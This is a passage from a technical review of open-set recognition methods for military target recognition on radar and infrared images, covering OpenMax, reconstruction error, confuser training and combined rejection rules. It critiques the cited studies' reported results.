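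The recipe for choosing OpenMax's settings uses a sample of unseen-class images, so in practice OpenMax doesn't always rely on the known classes alone. Increasing one of these settings, the tail size, made the system reject more unseen-class images, but beyond 20 it rejected too many known ones. With only 30 training images of a vehicle, the 20 largest distances would be most of the data rather than just its tail.

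Later methods have tried to simplify or replace OpenMax. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *MetaMax*, model the class scores directly, without class averages or distances, and report better results than OpenMax. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, found that two methods based on binary classifiers were better than OpenMax at identifying unknown images in tests on satellite images of ships.

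### OpenMax on radar data

Stewart-Burger (2023), in *Classification of Synthesised ISAR Images of Small Complex Targets*, compared OpenMax against a confidence threshold on simulated inverse synthetic aperture radar (ISAR) images. ISAR uses the target's own rotation to form an image. The known classes were a multirotor drone and a cruise missile, and the unseen ones were a model aircraft and a flying saucer. The study used the F1 score, which combines the share of issued labels that are correct with the share of each class that the system finds.

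OpenMax scored 0.799 and the confidence threshold 0.798. Both made most of their errors by labelling unseen targets as drones. According to Stewart-Burger, this happens because a network trained only to separate drones from missiles keeps the features that distinguish the two and discards much of what would identify a third kind of object.

His settings may also explain the near-tie. He set α to 1, which makes the factor (α − i)/α in the published formula zero for the top class, so OpenMax would leave every known score unchanged. His code may have counted ranks differently, but if it followed the formula, the near-tie is not evidence against the method.

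Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) got better results on range profiles, which record the strength of the radar echo at each distance along the line of sight. In *JointHRRP-Net*, they trained the system on nine simulated aircraft types, held out three more and added electronic jamming to every profile. With OpenMax, the system accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft and had an accuracy of 96.3% on the known classes. The AUROC was 0.905.

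They do not report how many unseen aircraft the system accepted, but the rate could be high. If the acceptance decision and the AUROC used the same score, the system must have accepted at least 9% of the unseen aircraft, since a lower rate would put the AUROC above 0.905. If the scores of known and unseen aircraft also followed two normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.905 with 99.75% of known aircraft accepted would mean the system accepted about 83% of the unseen ones.

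### Reconstruction error

A reconstruction method trains a network to compress an image of a known class into a few numbers and then redraw it. The novelty score is the difference between the image and the redrawing. In the simplest case, the network can draw only the average member of the predicted class, so the score is the squared distance to the class mean. A more capable network can also reproduce normal variation, such as a change in viewing angle.

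A network that can redraw anything will also redraw unseen vehicles well, so its errors won't show that they are unknown. Stewart-Burger limited this ability by using a capsule network, which describes each class with a short list of numbers, in this case 16. Before redrawing, the system erased the numbers for every class except the predicted one. It therefore had to redraw a flying saucer as a drone or a missile, and usually did so badly.

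The system got only 54 of 16,872 test images wrong at a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 decibels, where the signal is about 250 times as strong as the noise. However, Stewart-Burger chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on a validation set, a method that requires some examples of unseen targets. The test also had only two unseen classes, and neither was designed to resemble a drone or a missile.

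More noise made known targets look novel. The network had learned to reconstruct clean targets, so even a perfect reconstruction differed from a noisy image by the noise. The mean squared error, the usual measure of this difference, then equals the noise power, which is 63 times as high at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 decibels as at 24.

Stewart-Burger solved much of this problem by replacing the squared error with the correlation between the two images. If the redrawing is perfect and the noise adds to the pixel values, the correlation falls only from 0.998 at 24 decibels to 0.89 at 6. With correlation, the F1 score stayed above 0.9 down to 6 decibels. With squared error, it stayed above 0.95 only down to 15 decibels and then dropped quickly. The same classifier separated drones from missiles almost perfectly at −3 decibels, so noise that doesn't affect classification can still make a novelty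 test unreliable.

### A second network for infrared images

In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) left the classifier unchanged and trained another network to check its answer. They used a US Army collection of mid-wave infrared images. The seven known types included howitzers and armoured carriers, and the four unseen types were a pickup, an SUV, the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun.

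The checking network is trained with a squared-error loss to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This loss penalises outputs that are too high as well as those that are too low, so unlike cross-entropy it fixes the level of the scores. The system then takes the output for each class, subtracts the average output for genuine members of that class, and divides by their standard deviation. It multiplies the result by the classifier's probability for that class, and rejects the image as unknown if the largest product is below a threshold.

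The rule as printed can choose the wrong class when standardised outputs are negative, as they are for about half the genuine members of a class. Suppose a real howitzer has a probability of 99% and a standardised output of −0.5 for its own class, which gives a product of −0.495. Another class might have a probability of 0.1% and an output of −20, which gives −0.02. The rule would choose this second class because its product is larger. A builder can correct this by taking the label from the classifier and checking only that class's output.

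Cuellar and colleagues compared SCOUR with a carefully trained ordinary classifier in the style of Vaze and colleagues, and with two other methods, CAC and ARPL+CS. CAC trains the network to form tight clusters around fixed class centres, while ARPL+CS generates artificial confusing samples and adds them to the training data. Each table cell gives the AUROC, then the accuracy on known classes.

| Known types | SCOUR | Ordinary classifier | CAC | ARPL+CS |
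|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mixed types | 0.897, 82.9% | 0.796, 79.9% | 0.760, 81.8% | 0.560, 57.6% |
| Tracked (wheeled unseen) | 0.79, 78.7% | 0.53, 78.3% | 0.67, 76.1% | 0.61, 27.8% |
| Wheeled (tracked unseen) | 0.87, 69.9% | 0.80, 75.9% | 0.53, 79.6% | 0.45, 55.1% |

The tracked split is the best evidence for the checking network, because SCOUR and the ordinary classifier were almost equally accurate on the known types but differed widely on the unseen ones. The comparison with ARPL+CS shows little, because the training of ARPL+CS had probably gone wrong. It classified only 27.8% of the tracked vehicles correctly, compared with about 20% for guessing among five types.

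On the wheeled split, SCOUR was the best at rejecting unseen vehicles but the second-worst at naming known ones. Cuellar and colleagues measured accuracy on the classifier alone, which suggests that SCOUR's lower accuracy came from differences in training. A user who chose SCOUR would still get accuracy ten points lower than CAC's.

In the mixed split, replacing the classifier with ResNet-18, a somewhat more complex network, raised accuracy from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.822. This is a small exception to the link between accuracy and rejection that Vaze and colleagues found, so a builder who upgrades the classifier should measure rejection again. The study also used CIFAR-10, but the published accuracy and AUROC for all three rival methods have the same digits, such as 78.13% and 0.7813. This looks like an error in the table, so the infrared results are more reliable.

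Even an AUROC of 0.897 leaves many unseen vehicles with a known label. If the scores for known and unseen vehicles followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that accepted 95% of known vehicles would also accept about 44% of unseen ones, compared with 68% for the ordinary classifier. The AUROC also combines pickups with T-72s, although mistaking a pickup for a howitzer has very different consequences from mistaking a tank for one.

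### Vehicles that the detector never finds

Most of these tests start from an image already cropped around an object. Bapst and colleagues, for example, assume that an earlier stage has located the aircraft. In a working system, that stage is a detector that was also trained on the known types. Montoya, Bouguerra and colleagues note in *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) that most object detectors are designed on the assumption that the categories in use will match those in training.

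Suppose a detector finds 60% of vehicles from unknown classes and the novelty test flags 80% of those. The operator sees a flag for 48% of the unknown vehicles, a wrong label for 12% and nothing for the other 40%. The false acceptance rate over all unknown vehicles is 12%, lower than the 20% that a test on cropped images would show, but only because the detector missed so many. Reports on a complete system should give the share of missed vehicles separately.

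Lowering the detector's threshold finds more unseen vehicles, but it also passes on more rocks, bushes and buildings, which are unfamiliar too. Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025), who work on drones that must detect other aircraft, observe that methods with a single uncertainty score often confuse unseen objects with background clutter. Their system adds a step after detection that separates unknown objects from background. Without this distinction, operators may get so many flags on empty ground that they stop checking them.

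### Choosing a score

The choice depends first on what the builder can access in the classifier. If a supplier provides only class probabilities, the builder cannot use scores taken from inside the network and would need a separate model that works from the image, such as a reconstruction network or Bapst and colleagues' one-target models. A builder with access to the raw scores can use the maximum logit, energy and OpenMax, and one with access to the features can use the distance methods.

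With full access, it makes sense to start with the maximum logit or energy from a well-trained classifier, since either takes almost no computation. The nearest-neighbour distance on normalised features is a good second choice. A more complicated method should beat both on the same network. OpenMax has more settings than these methods and mixed results on radar, so it is hard to recommend as a starting point.

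The choice of score also depends on the number of images. A nearest-neighbour score needs a k well below the number of images in the smallest class. When some vehicles have only a few dozen images, the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features may work better, because all the classes contribute to one covariance matrix. If there are still fewer images in total than feature dimensions, the builder can first compress the features to fewer dimensions.

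Speed is less of a concern than it used to be. In Stewart-Burger's tests, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier took 49 milliseconds per image, about 1,100 times as long as a small neural network, while the capsule network took 0.7 milliseconds. The nearest-neighbour time grows with the training set, but Sun and colleagues note that modern approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images. Memory may be the tighter limit on a small drone.

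Noise can reverse the ranking of the scores, so the builder should repeat the comparison at the worst signal quality expected in use. The held-out known images should also cover the full range of expected signal quality. If they are all clean, the threshold will reject many known vehicles when images are noisy.

As with ambiguity, a single novelty threshold for all classes can reject most of a rare class unnoticed, while separate thresholds require enough held-out images of each class. If a class has only 20 such images, the threshold for accepting 95% of them depends on a single image.

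If the unseen vehicles are likely to be close variants or good decoys, changing the score will probably help less than adding another sensor or collecting examples. In the numerical example, the distance rule that wrongly flags 5% of B already catches 20% of the near class, and the maximum possible at that false-alarm rate is 26%.

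## Training with examples of vehicles outside the target list

Developers usually have some images of vehicles outside the target list, such as tractors, civilian lorries or armour that the mission does not need to name. They can use these as known confusers, training the classifier not to label them as targets in the hope that it will also reject confusers it has never seen. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* that standard training objectives do not train a radar classifier to handle novel targets.

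### Equal probabilities for confusers

A common approach adds one extra class for everything that is not a target. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, object that this forces the features of all confusers into one region, even when a confuser shares many features with a target. Their entropic open-set loss adds no class. It trains the network to give a confuser the same probability for every target. With K target classes and softmax probabilities S₁ to S_K, the loss J_E for one image is

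target of class c: J_E = −log S_c

confuser: J_E = −(log S₁ + log S₂ + … + log S_K) / K

With three classes, a confuser with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a loss of 2.03. The loss is lowest, at 1.10, when all three probabilities are 1/3.

Let u be the probability, in the training mix, that an image shows a confuser. Minimising the loss exactly then gives

confidence = (1 − u) × (ordinary confidence) + u/K.

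Confuser training therefore supplies the estimate of u that an ordinary classifier lacks, but only for the confusers in the training set.

Suppose the developers in the numerical example train on one confuser class that is as common as each of A and B, and the system issues a label only when its confidence is at least 0.62. The table adds an unseen class centred at −6, which is as far below A as the far class is above B.

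| Confuser used in training | Known inputs rejected | Near class accepted | Far class accepted | Class at −6 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Far class | 1.4% | 98% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Near class | 3.9% | 74% | Almost none | 100% |

Training on the far class hardly changes the result for the near one. Training on the near class makes the system reject everything above about 5.65, which includes the far class but also more genuine vehicles. Training on either confuser does not help the system reject the class at −6. A real network might behave differently in that region because it has almost no training data there, but the loss does not train it to have low confidence. The three-standard-deviation distance rule would catch 99.9% of that class, so confuser training does not replace a novelty score.

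Equal probabilities also prevent the operator from telling whether a vehicle was rejected as ambiguous or as unknown. After training on the far class, readings of 2 and 10 both get a confidence of about 0.5.

### Small features for confusers

The Objectosphere loss, from the same work, adds a term for the length of the image's feature vector, written ‖F‖ and called the feature magnitude:

target: J_E + λ × max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²

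confuser: J_E + λ × ‖F‖²

Here ξ is the smallest magnitude a target should have, and λ sets the weight of the new term. If ξ is 50, a target with a magnitude of 30 adds 400λ to the loss, a target with a magnitude of 60 adds nothing, and a confuser with a magnitude of 5 adds 25λ. Vaze and colleagues found that images from unseen classes tend to have short feature vectors anyway, and this loss strengthens that tendency. An ambiguous target should keep a long vector, so magnitude could in principle distinguish ambiguous targets from unknown ones.

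Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with letters as confusers, then tested it on Devanagari characters. With ordinary training, the average feature magnitude was 95 for digits and 32 for the unseen characters. It was 50 for digits and 1.5 for the unseen characters with the entropic loss, and 77 and 2.2 with the Objectosphere loss. The entropic loss has no magnitude term, but it still shrinks the features because a zero vector gives every class the same score, provided the last layer adds no constants.

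Another experiment used a network trained on CIFAR-10, with half of the CIFAR-100 class groups as confusers and the other half as unseen classes. The table shows the share of known images that each system labelled correctly when it accepted 1% of images from unseen classes.

| Training | Digits, unseen characters | CIFAR-10, unseen CIFAR-100 classes | CIFAR-10, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confusers | 8% | 23% | 46% |
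| Extra class for confusers | 75% | 34% | 48% |
| Entropic loss | 96% | 35% | 43% |
| Objectosphere loss | 97% | 36% | 51% |
| Objectosphere, confidence × magnitude | No gain | 43% | 55% |

Training with confusers improves rejection greatly on digits and modestly on photographs. On house numbers, the entropic loss did slightly worse than training without confusers, so training on some confusers can weaken a network's rejection of others.

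### Large collections of unrelated images

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied nearly the same loss to confusers unrelated to the task. They trained an existing classifier for a few more rounds, adding the confuser loss at half weight on images from a large web collection. At a threshold that caught 95% of outside images, outlier exposure cut the share of known images wrongly flagged from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100.

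Web photographs are easy to collect, but they help mostly with unseen classes that are very different from the known ones. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (*Mixture Outlier Exposure*, 2021) trained classifiers on some types of aircraft and cars and held out others. They removed every image related to their test subjects from the outlier collection. The table gives false acceptance rates averaged over three splits, with thresholds set to accept 95% of known images.

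| Known classes | Unseen classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Mixed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Other aircraft types | 79% | 80% | 71% |
| Aircraft | Cars, birds and butterflies | 29% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Cars | Other car types | 44% | 48% | 31% |
| Cars | Aircraft, birds and butterflies | 13% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Outlier exposure almost eliminated false acceptance of unrelated objects but did not reduce it for unseen aircraft or cars. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's features, the web images surrounded the unrelated objects but did not cover most of the region near the known types.

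The remedy in the last column pastes part of a web image into a target image and lowers the desired confidence in proportion. With ten target classes, an image that is 70% tank gets a desired confidence of 0.7 + 0.3/10, or 0.73. The mixtures cover some of the empty region, and accuracy on known classes also rose by about one percentage point. But the system still accepts 71% of unseen aircraft, which is far too many for practical use.

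Two other studies found that unrelated photographs are poor confusers for specialised images. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images carry little information for finding subtle defects in manufactured parts. *RODEO* (2025) compared ImageNet photographs with outliers generated to suit each dataset. Using the generated outliers instead of the photographs raised the detection score from 61.8 to 87.3 on head CT scans, but only from 87.3 to 87.4 on CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs. Radar images resemble photographs even less than CT scans do, so photographs collected from the web are unlikely to help much in training a radar system.

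### Generated confusers

If suitable confusers are scarce, a second network can generate some. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, start from a classifier with one reciprocal point per target, which represents everything that is not that target. For an image with m features f, the distance from the reciprocal point P_k of class k is

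d_k = ‖f − P_k‖²/m − f·P_k.

The probability of class k is proportional to exp(γd_k), where γ is a constant and d_k is the image's distance from the reciprocal point of class k, so an image far from the "not a tank" point is probably a tank. Another loss term penalises targets that lie more than a learned distance from their own class's reciprocal point. The two terms push the targets to the edge of a bounded region and leave the middle for unknown objects. The system treats an image as unknown when it is close to all the reciprocal points.

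The generator then learns to make confusing samples, which are images that a third network, the discriminator, classifies as real and that lie equally far from every reciprocal point. The classifier learns to assign equal probabilities to the classes for these images, much as in the entropic loss.

The generated images reduced false acceptance of house numbers from 46% to 21% when CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes and 95% of known images were accepted. False acceptance of CIFAR-100 images, which are more similar to CIFAR-10, fell only from 53% to 51.5%. Like web photographs, the generated images therefore help less when unknown images resemble the known classes.

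The method is also fragile because networks usually rescale their features using averages over each batch of training images, and generated images distort these averages. When the generated images did not have separate averages, false acceptance of house numbers rose to 55%, and training on digits eventually collapsed. The same method, called ARPL+CS, had very poor accuracy in Cuellar and colleagues' infrared tests, possibly for a similar reason.

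Real confusers worked better than generated ones in a direct comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.881 on CIFAR-10 using the classifier's ordinary confidence, 0.896 after training with generated images and 0.972 after adding real web images. Adding noise to known images did not help, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern.

Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, combined reciprocal points with sets of labels designed to omit the true target no more often than a chosen error rate. *Threshold free Adaptive Open set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition* describes a method that generates radar images of imaginary unknown classes and increases the differences between images with the same label so that they do not all look alike. It reports better results than several other methods on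 MSTAR.

A physics-based simulator can produce more realistic images, but realism alone may not improve rejection. In *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) simulated the radar signatures of spinning drone rotors. Their generator takes the number of rotors, blade length and rotation speed as inputs, and is penalized for images that contradict them. They trained a classifier on three types of aircraft and a bird, and held out a racing drone and a six-rotor drone.

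| Added training data | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 0.452 |
| Noise and shifts | 91.0% | 0.508 |
| Ordinary generator | 78.0% | 0.455 |
| Physics-based generator | 91.1% | 0.557 |

All four AUROCs are close to chance. With only the racing drone held out, the physics-based generator scored 0.245, so the system usually rated the unseen drone as more familiar than the known types. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan attribute a low AUROC in another test to a tighter boundary around the known classes, but AUROC does not depend on the boundary's position.

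The paper emphasises that the features separated the two unseen drones from each other almost perfectly. Training without any generated data did this equally well, and sorting unknown drones into groups is of little use if the system cannot first tell that they are unknown. The generator produced more examples across the range of possible rotors, but the system was not trained to reject any of them, so the experiment is weak evidence about using simulated images as confusers.

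### Targets as one another's confusers

Even without outside images, each target can serve as a confuser for the others. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), a study with co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory, added a yes-or-no classifier for each target to an ordinary network. The ordinary part picks the most likely target, and that target's yes-or-no classifier then accepts or rejects the label.

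For an image of class y, the added loss is

−log p_y − log(1 − p_j),

where p_y is the output of the correct yes-or-no classifier and p_j is the highest output among the others. If a truck image gets 0.9 from the truck classifier, 0.3 from the howitzer classifier and 0.05 from the tank classifier, training raises the first and lowers the second. Using only the most confused rival keeps the many negative examples from overwhelming the positive ones.

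The team used visible and thermal images of eight civilian and military vehicles. Each random split had five known vehicles and three unseen ones. Across all distances, AUROC was 0.929 on thermal images, compared with 0.920 for plain confidence, and 0.949 on visible images, compared with 0.947. These gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

Accuracy with "unknown" counted as a sixth class improved much more, from 78.1% to 86.4% on thermal images. That measure depends heavily on the threshold, which the study reports only for its own method (0.9). Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better threshold.

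Safaei and colleagues described their work as the first on open-set target recognition, although Bapst and colleagues had published work on it for aircraft in 2017. The idea is useful because it needs no extra data, but the confusers can only be as varied as the target list.

### Known confusers in a radar experiment

The closest published test of confuser training for this problem is *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025). In it, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, two of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, examined whether extra computing could make up for a shortage of measured radar images.

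Flynn and colleagues used a dataset that extends SAMPLE with more MSTAR vehicles. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* describes SAMPLE as pairing measured MSTAR images of ten vehicle classes with careful simulations. Flynn and colleagues treated ten classes in the extended set as mission targets and three as known confusers, and kept the remaining classes as unseen confusers for testing.

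The training data contained simulated images of the targets and known confusers, plus 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 measured ones, or at most about 19 per class. The test set contained all the other measured images. For each amount of measured data, the researchers trained 25 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They used the Objectosphere loss with ξ set to 50.

To combine the networks, the system averages their feature magnitudes and rejects an image if the average falls below a threshold. For accepted images, it averages the networks' raw class scores and picks the highest. A second version feeds all the scores into a small calibration network, which learns how much weight to give each one.

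| Networks | Measured training images | AUROC | Target accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.823 | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 25, averaged | 0 | 0.797 | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| 25, with calibration network | 0 | 0.813 | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| One | 250 | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 25, averaged | 250 | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| 25, with calibration network | 250 | 0.951 | 91.8% | 76.3% |

Target accuracy is calculated without confusers or the rejection threshold. Overall accuracy includes both, and a confuser counts as correct only if the system rejects it.

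Adding measured images helped far more than adding networks. With 250 measured images, a single network's target accuracy doubled, and averaging 25 networks then added six percentage points. With simulated data alone, averaging made every result worse. The accompanying text says averaging improved AUROC for every amount of measured data, but the results table contradicts this.

Averaging cancels errors that differ between networks, but not errors they share. All 25 networks learned from the same simulator, so they share any errors caused by differences between simulated and real radar data. The fall in AUROC from 0.823 to 0.797 may also be partly chance, since the first figure comes from a single network that could have been better than most.

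### Why many confusers still pass

Flynn and colleagues report that the system labelled many confusers as target classes 6 and 9, despite its high AUROC of 0.952. A confuser that looks more novel than 90% of targets but more familiar than the other 10% lowers AUROC very little. But a threshold that accepts 95% of targets will accept that confuser too.

The researchers chose the threshold with the largest gap between the share of confusers rejected and the share of targets rejected. An AUROC of 0.952 means this gap is at least 69 percentage points on the same images. At a gap of 69 points, the system could accept 31% of the confusers while rejecting no targets, or accept fewer confusers while rejecting some targets. Accepting confusers, rejecting targets and mislabeling accepted targets all lower overall accuracy.

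A high average AUROC can also hide one type of confuser that is hard to reject. Suppose a test has five equally common unseen confusers, four with an AUROC of 0.99 and one with 0.80, for an average of 0.952. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 95% of targets also accepts about 5% of each easy confuser and 68% of the hard one. The concentration of errors in two target classes suggests a similar pattern, though the study does not give results for each confuser.

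Flynn and colleagues' published rule rejects images by feature magnitude alone, which the calibration network does not change. They credit this network with rejecting about 10% more of the confusers, but the extra rejections must have some other cause, such as a different threshold.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with networks trained without the three known confusers, so it cannot show how much of the rejection came from confuser training.

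### Choosing confusers that help with others

The main risk is that the network learns to recognise few confusers beyond those it was shown. The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* notes that few studies have examined how the choice of outliers affects detection. The existing experiments still offer some guidance to people building these systems.

Confusers should resemble the targets. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier to reject letters also helped it reject photographs, but training it to reject photographs did not help it reject letters. For a tank recogniser, other tracked vehicles are therefore better confusers than cars, and cars are better than empty fields. Confusers should not include variants of a target that the system is meant to label with their parent class, because training would teach the network to reject them.

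Variety matters more than the number of images. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10 classes from CIFAR-100, its average precision in detecting outside images was 78.5%. This rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. The three confusers in the radar experiment may therefore be too few, and ten images of a new vehicle would probably help more than a hundred more of an old one. Training should still include some easy confusers, since concentrating on the hardest ones made the classifier slightly worse at detecting noise.

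Targets and confusers should also come from the same sensors, places and processing. If every target image is simulated and every confuser image is measured, a network can minimise the loss by learning to tell simulated images from measured ones, and it may then reject real targets. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar problem with text, where detection improved significantly after they processed the outliers to look more like the known data. The radar experiment avoided the most obvious version of this problem by including simulated images of both targets and confusers.

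Unlabelled images from the area of operations can also supply examples of unlisted vehicles. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, proved that training for low confidence on such images can separate known from unknown objects if the images include unknowns similar to those met later and the known and unknown objects do not overlap. Nobody has to remove the listed vehicles from the images first, because training on the labelled data raises the model's confidence on those vehicles again. With ten classes and a weight of 0.5 on the low-confidence loss, a listed vehicle equally common in the labelled and unlabelled data ends up with a confidence of 0.70, and an unknown one with 0.10.

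This approach suits a military user who has hours of unlabelled drone video, but the correction works only for listed vehicles that look as they do in the training data. If the field images show a listed tank under a new camouflage net, nothing offsets the push towards low confidence, and the network learns to reject the tank. An analyst should therefore check a sample of the field images and label any listed vehicles that look different from those in the training data.

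## Combining the two tests into one decision

A confidence threshold misses vehicles far from every known class, and a distance-based novelty score misses readings that fall between two known classes. Using both removes more wrong labels than using either alone. But the best way to combine them depends on how measurements of the unseen vehicles are distributed, and the builder has no data on that.

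### A batch of 1,000 detections

Suppose the system in the numerical example processes 1,000 detections. The known classes, A and B, account for 450 each, and the far and near unseen classes account for 50 each. The confidence test, with a threshold of 0.9, rejects readings between 1.45 and 2.55. The three-standard-deviation novelty test rejects those below −3 or above 7.

| Tests used | Known vehicles mislabelled | Far class labelled | Near class labelled | All wrong labels | Correct labels |
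|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 120.5 | 880 |
| Confidence | 4.9 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 104.5 | 834 |
| Novelty | 20.5 | 0.1 | 48.9 | 69.4 | 878 |
| Both | 4.9 | 0.1 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 833 |

With the confidence test alone, the system issues about 104 wrong labels, because the threshold rejects almost none of the 100 unseen vehicles. Adding the novelty test reduces this to about 53 and removes only one correct label. Nearly all the remaining errors come from the near class, which passes both tests.

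### The best possible rule

Narasimhan and colleagues derived the best rule for a system that handles both known and unseen classes. They give a weight of c_in to rejecting a known vehicle, c_out to giving a known label to an unseen one, and 1 − c_in − c_out to mislabelling a known one. These weights also account for how common unseen vehicles are.

For a given image, let p be the largest class probability. Let D be the density of such images under the unseen classes divided by their density under the known ones. Issuing the label has an expected cost proportional to the left side of the following inequality, and rejecting the image has a cost proportional to the right side. The system should therefore reject when

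(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × D > c_in.

This is their Lemma 3.1. If the known classes could never produce the image, the system should always reject it.

If c_out is zero, labelling an unseen vehicle carries no penalty. The second term disappears, and the rule becomes Chow's, with a rejection cost of c_in / (1 − c_in). If c_in and c_out add up to one, mislabelling a known vehicle carries no penalty. The first term disappears, and the system rejects when D exceeds c_in / (1 − c_in). This is a pure novelty test of the kind given by the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

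In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) derived the same form of rule from three versions of the problem. In the first, the builder assigns a penalty to each outcome. In the second, the builder sets a minimum coverage and a maximum false acceptance rate, then minimises errors among the known inputs that the system labels. The third replaces the limit on false acceptance with a minimum for the share of labelled inputs that come from known classes.

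All three versions reject an image when (1 − p) + μD exceeds a threshold λ, and they differ only in the values of μ and λ. The version with a false acceptance limit best suits someone building a military system, because it doesn't require knowing how common unseen vehicles will be.

### What the builder has to assume

Nobody can calculate D from the training data, because D includes the density of classes missing from those data. The builder has to assume something about those classes, and the assumption can change the rule a great deal.

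Suppose the penalty is 1 for any wrong label, 0.1 for rejecting a known vehicle, and 0 for rejecting one from an unseen class. Suppose also that 10% of inputs come from unseen classes, as in the batch. The best rule then rejects a reading when (1 − p) + D/9 exceeds 0.1. The table shows the results of this rule under three assumptions about the unseen classes.

| Assumed readings of unseen vehicles | Highest reading labelled B | Known vehicles rejected | Near class accepted |
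|---|---|---|---|
| All from the far class | 6.87 | 7% | 96% |
| Spread evenly from −20 to 20 | 5.99 | 11% | 83% |
| Half from the far class, half from the near | 4.39 | 25% | 26% |

Assuming that every unseen vehicle belongs to the far class gives almost the same upper limit as the three-standard-deviation rule. But it sets no lower limit, so the system would label an unseen vehicle with a reading of −6 as A.

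If we assume that unseen vehicles are equally likely to produce any reading, D depends only on how common a reading is among known vehicles. The novelty part of the rule then becomes a threshold on the density of known vehicles' readings, as in Dubuisson and Masson's distance reject. A builder who uses such a threshold is in effect making the same assumption about unseen vehicles.

The last assumption is correct for the batch. Using it cuts the number of wrong labels from 53 to about 18, but the system now rejects about 220 of the 900 known vehicles instead of 62. Under the stated penalties, this trade is worthwhile because the total penalty falls from about 60 to 40. An operator who finds 220 rejections intolerable is in effect assigning each rejection a penalty above 0.1.

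The weighted sum can also reject a reading that would pass two separate tests. Under the last assumption, a reading of 2.57 has an error probability of 0.093 and a novelty term of 0.015, which are each below 0.1 but add up to 0.108. Only about three of the 900 known vehicles have readings on which the two approaches disagree, because ambiguous and novel readings mostly lie in different ranges. In this example, the assumed density matters far more than the choice between a sum and two thresholds.

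### Two thresholds or a weighted sum

Two separate thresholds are the simplest approximation. The builder can set both using known vehicles, and the two scores can be on different scales. If each test rejects 5% of known vehicles, together they reject between 5% and 10%, so the builder should check coverage with both tests running.

A weighted sum needs a value for μ. Franc and colleagues choose μ and λ together by searching for the best result on validation images, which must include some from unseen classes. They illustrate the benefit with three known classes centred at −1, 1 and 3, and an unseen class in a narrow band around 3. In this example, the system must label at least 70% of known inputs and accept at most 20% of unseen ones.

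With exact distributions, D alone gives an error rate of 15.7% on the labelled known inputs. The error probability alone cannot meet the two requirements. The best weighted sum meets them with an error rate of 13.3%.

The gain was much smaller in a test with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unseen ones. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 0.68% with confidence alone, 0.67% with nearest-neighbour distance alone and 0.65% with both. AUROC was 0.896 for distance alone and for the combination. Franc and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that combined scores consistently beat the others on every measure. With handwritten digits as the known classes and clothing as the unseen ones, a single score reached an AUROC of 0.985, above both combinations.

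### Plug-in estimators

Narasimhan and colleagues propose putting estimates of p and D directly into their rule. When only known classes are available, they take p from the classifier and use an existing novelty score in place of 1/D. They prove that the extra loss from using estimates is limited by the average errors in the estimated class probabilities and density ratio. The guarantee is therefore of little use if the novelty score is a poor estimate of the ratio.

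The scale of the score matters here, unlike with a separate novelty threshold. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of images unchanged but halves the novelty term in the sum, so a score with an excellent AUROC may still give a poor combined rule until the builder rescales it.

In experiments with ImageNet as the known classes, the plug-in rule's performance depended on the novelty score, even with the same network and formula. The experiments measured risk across all rejection rates, counting an accepted unseen image three times as heavily as a mislabelled known one. With a score based on the size of the features, the plug-in rule did worse than plain confidence on all eight outside collections. With a score based on how far the features lie outside the subspace typical of known images, it did better on five and worse on three.

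Their other estimator learns D from unlabelled images collected in use, such as drone video. Such images include known vehicles, so training a network to separate them from the labelled data estimates the wrong ratio. If R is the density of the field images divided by that of the known classes, and π is the share of field images that show known classes, then

D = (R − π) / (1 − π).

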